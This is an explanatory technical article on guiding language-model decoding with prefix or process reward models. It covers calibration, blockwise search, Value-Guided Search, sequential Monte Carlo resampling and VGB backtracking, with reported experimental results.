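Park and colleagues found that, for a small reasoning model's solutions to AIME competition problems, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 51 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. Retraining only the scorer's output layer on rollout results cut this to 7 points. The new layer predicts a range for the chance of success, so software can use a cautious estimate. Simpler corrections, which rescale every score by the same rule, worked less well because the errors varied from problem to problem. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) extended the approach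 to give an estimate at any level of caution. This improved calibration substantially for scorers that already ranked partial solutions reliably.

A correction may not carry over to harder problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a model that judges complete answers, using problems of mixed difficulty, and then tested it on a harder set. The model gave these answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked answers well, scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89% of the time.

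A well-calibrated scorer can still rank tokens poorly, so a developer should also use rollouts to check how it ranks different continuations of the same half-finished response. Even correctly ranked scores can guide decoding poorly. If two tokens have true chances of 20% and 40%, scores of 0.8 and 0.9 rank them correctly, but using those scores in Bayes' rule would favour the better token by only 1.1 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

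Good results on finished text don't guarantee good token scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that ten reward models ranked single tokens very differently, even when the models came from the same developer. In *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025), a translation scorer that uses only the preceding text at each token correlated with human ratings twice as strongly as the translation model's own log-probabilities. This is encouraging, but the ratings were for complete translations, and log-probabilities did poorly on this test.

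The last check is whether guidance beats best-of-K with the same amount of computation, including all generated text and scoring time. Mañas and colleagues found that guidance with five candidates for each sentence produced descriptions with fewer false objects than best-of-K with 30 complete descriptions, while generating about a sixth as much text. They measured this with a standard benchmark rather than the reward model that guided the writing.

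The maths search had no such advantage. It generated eight candidates for the next step of every partial solution it kept. When each method produced one finished solution, the search did better than independent sampling but generated roughly eight times as much text. With 32 finished solutions each, it did worse, despite a similar difference in the amount of text generated. However, that comparison counted independent sampling as successful if any of its solutions was correct. Best-of-K also has to pick the correct one, so its results would depend on a reward model too.

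## Is it better to score blocks of text than single tokens?

Scoring blocks is usually better when the prefix scorer is unreliable, because each score draws on more text and the software makes fewer choices. However, mistakes last longer before the software can correct them, and it can choose only among the blocks it samples. In experiments, the best block length ranged from 32 tokens for chat replies to 4,096 for long maths solutions. Software can also recover from bad choices by keeping several partial responses or by deleting text.

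### From one token to the whole response

In blockwise decoding, the base model writes K continuations of the same prefix, each M tokens long. The software keeps the continuation with the highest prefix score and repeats the process until the response ends. If a block is as long as the whole response, this is best-of-K. If a block is one token, the software chooses at every token, as in token-level guidance.

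Mudgal and colleagues use a formula that limits how far these choices can move the text from the base model:

KL divergence ≤ number of blocks × (log K − (K − 1) ÷ K)

For a response of 128 tokens with four candidates per block, this gives:

| Block length | Choices | Tokens generated | Tokens per candidate before a choice | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 512 | 1 | 81 |
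| 32 | 4 | 512 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 128 (best-of-4) | 1 | 512 | 128 | 0.6 |

All three settings generate the same amount of text, but shorter blocks allow much more selection. Whether that helps depends on the scorer. Suppose a response has four sentences, each with a 50% chance of a mistake, and succeeds only if all four are correct. The base model succeeds 6% of the time. Best-of-4 succeeds 23% of the time if the software can recognise a correct finished response. Choosing the best of four candidates for each sentence succeeds 77% of the time if the scorer is perfect, but 6% if it picks at random. To beat best-of-4, the scorer has to pick a correct sentence more than 69% of the time.

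Long blocks also make rare continuations harder to find. Token-level guidance can raise the probability of any token on its shortlist. But there are too many possible 32-token blocks to list, so blockwise decoding can only choose a good one if it happens to sample it.

### Early results from Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues compared token-level guidance, blockwise decoding and best-of-K on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The first test rewarded longer replies. Blockwise decoding with six candidates produced replies of about the same length as best-of-50, at a similar KL divergence. By the formula, choosing among six candidates in each of three blocks has a KL limit of 2.9, the same as choosing once among 50 responses, which may explain why so few candidates can be enough.

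This result depended on how the scorer was trained. The scorer trained with CD-Q matched best-of-K, but the one trained with CD-FUDGE made noisier length predictions and did much worse at choosing between blocks.

In the second test, a larger PaLM 2 model judged helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-level guidance gave little improvement and blockwise decoding gave much more, but neither matched best-of-K. This may be partly because best-of-K used the reward model itself, while the other two methods used prefix scorers that were less accurate even on complete responses. In a third test, on summaries, blockwise decoding again did worse than best-of-K.

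Token-level guidance also selects text differently from blockwise decoding, because it adjusts probabilities instead of keeping the top candidate. Comparing block lengths within blockwise decoding removes this difference. Longer blocks, up to 32 tokens, generally gave a better balance between quality and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test blocks longer than that because the efficiency gain over best-of-K would have disappeared.

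Even when blockwise decoding performs no better than best-of-K, it lets a user start reading after the first block. Best-of-K has to finish every candidate before it can show anything, which could mean a long wait for an essay.

### Value-Guided Search

Reasoning models write much longer responses, and much longer blocks seem to suit them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters to guide DeepSeek models on competition maths. They built its training data in four steps:

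1. DeepSeek models of four sizes wrote a total of 14 solutions to each of about 50,000 problems.
2. The software cut each solution at four random points, and the smallest model wrote a new ending from each.
3. A checker labelled every completed solution as correct, incorrect or unfinished.
4. The researchers removed problems that the smallest model never solved, which left 2.5 million solutions.

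Much like FUDGE's predictor, the value model learned to predict the label from every position in the new endings. Its score is the predicted probability of a correct answer.

With a budget of 256, the search holds 128 partial solutions at a time, generates two possible next blocks for each, and keeps the 128 highest-scoring results. For larger budgets, the researchers split the search into several smaller ones that run separately. The final answer is the one whose finished solutions have the highest total score.

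The table shows average accuracy on 120 problems from four high-school competitions. The last three methods generate about the same amount of text, and scoring the blocks adds less than 1% to the computation:

| Method with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 19.4% |
| Majority vote among 256 solutions | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
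| Block search, then weighted vote | 45.7% |

The value model therefore added 3.5 points by weighting the votes and another 2.5 by choosing blocks. The second gain is only about three problems, but accuracy was also lower when the software chose blocks at random and kept the weighted vote. Search helped less with other scorers, adding 1.7 points with a reward model trained on comparisons and 0.4 with each of two older process reward models.

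Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best among lengths from 16 to 16,384. The guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so the software typically made only two or three choices per solution. Shorter blocks likely did worse partly because 16 tokens are such a small part of a solution that two continuations of that length barely differ, so noise can easily determine which scores higher.

The value model also helped larger DeepSeek models, but the lead over majority voting shrank from 5.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may differ too much from the small model's endings in the training data.

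### Spending more samples on the opening

AdaSearch, a method by Quamar and colleagues, samples more candidates for the earlier blocks of a response than for the later ones. For a response of four blocks, it might sample six candidates for the first block, then three, two and one. This generates 12 blocks in total, the same as sampling three candidates for every block.

Quamar and colleagues tested eight models on two sets of safety prompts, film reviews that had to be positive, and school maths problems. GPT-4.1 compared each guided response with an unguided one. AdaSearch won more often than best-of-N with the same computing budget in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of safety prompts, it won 78% of comparisons, against 69% for best-of-N. The exception was Pythia-6.9B on maths, where both methods won less than a quarter of the time.

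Those results compare blocks with whole responses, so they don't isolate the effect of the schedule. A version that keeps several partial responses tests this more directly. On four models, starting with more candidates beat an even schedule by 1.7 to 5.4 points, and starting with fewer did worst. With 300 prompts per test, the smaller differences could be noise.

Quamar and colleagues attribute the advantage to candidates differing more in early blocks. The variance of their scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth. But this fall alone may not justify sampling six, three, two and then one candidate for successive blocks. If scores followed a bell curve and the gains from each block added up, sampling three candidates for every block would still give slightly higher scores. An opening also influences everything after it, which could make extra samples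 there more valuable.

Relying so heavily on the first block is risky because early scores are the least reliable. Reducing the number of candidates by 40% to 60% at each block gave the best results, while steeper reductions left too few choices for later blocks.

### How small errors add up

Even a scorer that is nearly right at every token can distort a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows this with an example in which the base model writes A, B or C with equal probability and the instruction is never to write C. Exact guidance would choose evenly between A and B. If the scorer overrates every prefix ending in A by 10%, the guided model writes A 52.4% of the time, which would be hard to notice in one token.

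The total variation distance from exact guidance is about 0.19 over 100 tokens, 0.55 over 1,000 and 0.98 over 10,000, at which point the two distributions barely overlap. For small errors, the distance grows with the square root of the length. Every response still avoids C, so a test that only checks whether responses follow the instruction would miss the problem.

The errors accumulate because the scores are inconsistent with one another. If each prefix's score equalled the average score one token later, as true values do, guidance would be exact for a slightly different reward, and the error would not grow with length. Training a scorer by regression, as in CD-FUDGE, does not guarantee this consistency.

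### Keeping several partial responses

One remedy is to write several responses in parallel and regularly replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. This is called sequential Monte Carlo. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, combined it with learned prefix scores, which they call twists. In its simplest form, each round has three steps:

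1. The base model adds a token or block to every partial response.
2. The software gives each one a weight, which is its new score divided by its score before the addition.
3. The software draws a new set of the same size, choosing each member at random in proportion to the weights. It can draw the same partial response more than once.

The drawn copies start the next round with equal weights. Dividing by the old score prevents the software from rewarding the same score twice.

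Suppose four replies must state all five conditions of a refund policy in fewer than 100 words. Each has 20 words so far, and all four had the same score before the latest block. Reply D has only introduced a list, so the scorer underrates it:

| Reply | New score | Share of the weight | Chance that no copy survives | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40% | 13% | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 30% | 24% | 40% |
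| C | 0.4 | 20% | 41% | 30% |
| D | 0.2 | 10% | 66% | 90% |

The software makes four draws and might get A, A, B and C. The two copies of A can continue differently, but D, by far the most promising reply, is gone. If the base model had finished all four original replies, at least one would have succeeded 98% of the time. With the new set, the chance is 90%.

The method could have corrected the mistake if it had kept D. Once the list was under way, D's score might have risen from 0.2 to 0.9, giving it a weight of 4.5, compared with 1 for a reply whose score stayed the same.

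With enough partial responses, the results approach the exact target distribution even if the scores are poor, because the last round uses the actual reward instead of a prediction. Poorer scores mean that more partial responses are needed. Zhao and colleagues tested this by searching for rare toxic stories from a very small model, as a developer might to find failures before release. Without prefix scores, even large samples generally contained no story that met their threshold. Resampling found such stories but needed many partial responses. Using the scores to guide each token as well cut that number by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made little difference. Good token-level guidance can therefore greatly reduce the need for resampling.

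### Protecting late bloomers

The software can also resample less often. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weight shares, and it estimates how many partial responses still carry significant weight. In the refund example, it is 1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 3.3 out of 4. With a threshold of 2, the software would skip resampling and D would survive.

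The effective sample size can be misleading after a draw. If all four replies were copies of A, their equal weights would give an effective sample size of 4, though they contain only one distinct reply. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) examines this mismatch in diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right.

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that overconfident early scores often caused such losses on maths problems. Their method makes the draw more even in the first half of a solution whenever the effective sample size is low. In the refund example, taking the square root of the scores would also make the draw more even, reducing D's chance of disappearing from 66% to 49%. An optional second repair writes one more step for each partial solution, adjusts the weights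 using that step's score, and then discards the step.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the more even draws raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.2% to 66.4%. Beam search, which always keeps the top-scoring partial solutions, reached 62.5%, and best-of-N reached 57.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the more even draws improved on ordinary resampling by only 0.8 points, or one problem out of 128.

Theory helps explain how many partial responses the method needs. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study how far each score departs from the average score one step later. They prove that if this error is at most about 1 divided by the number of steps, the computation grows manageably with length instead of exponentially. For a solution of 100 steps, that means an error of about 1%, which compounds to a factor of 2.7 by the end. A 10% error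 would compound to a factor of almost 14,000.

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee that depends on the average size of the scoring errors instead of the worst case. To keep the same guarantee when a response doubles in length, the method needs four times as many partial responses. They also ran resampling and best-of-N 100 times on each MATH-500 problem, using 32 partial or complete solutions per run. Resampling was more accurate on most problems. However, scores closer to the true values didn't lead to higher accuracy, and often went with lower accuracy. The theory predicts how closely the method matches its target distribution, which evidently isn't the same as how often it solves a problem.

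### Deleting text

The other remedy is to let the software go back. VGB, the algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, can delete the last token as well as add a new one. It chooses at random in proportion to these weights:

- **Delete the last token:** the score of the current prefix.
- **Add a particular token:** its base probability × the score of the prefix with that token attached.

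Suppose the current prefix has a score of 0.6, but the weights of all the possible next tokens add up to only 0.2. The earlier score was probably too high, and the software deletes the last token 75% of the time.

In the example with A, B and C, this removes the accumulated error. The inflated score makes the software 10% too likely to add an A relative to a B, but it also gives 10% too much weight to deleting that A, so the two errors cancel. Deletion can also help when a scorer can judge a token only after the next one appears. Such a scorer can't help choose that token, but it can still show that the software should go back.

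If VGB has access to the actual reward for finished responses, it approaches the exact distribution as long as the prefix scores stay within a constant factor of the true values. However, it deletes many of the tokens it writes. With perfect scores, the total weight for adding a token equals the weight for deleting one, so after the first token VGB deletes half the time. Reaching 100 tokens would then take about 10,000 moves on average. Resampling takes far fewer rounds because the partial responses grow in parallel, although it needs more memory to hold them.

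*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* tested VGB on small models. When the task was to complete strings of balanced brackets, no setting of blockwise decoding was both more accurate and more varied than VGB, with blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and up to 32 candidates. Another task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". A mask can enforce this rule but often leads to awkward wording. VGB used a simple score that assumed a fixed risk of failure at each remaining token. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the mask's across a wide range of settings.

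A chatbot can delete only text that the user hasn't seen. It could hold back the latest block while VGB revises it, but a mistake that becomes apparent 500 words later would already be on the screen.
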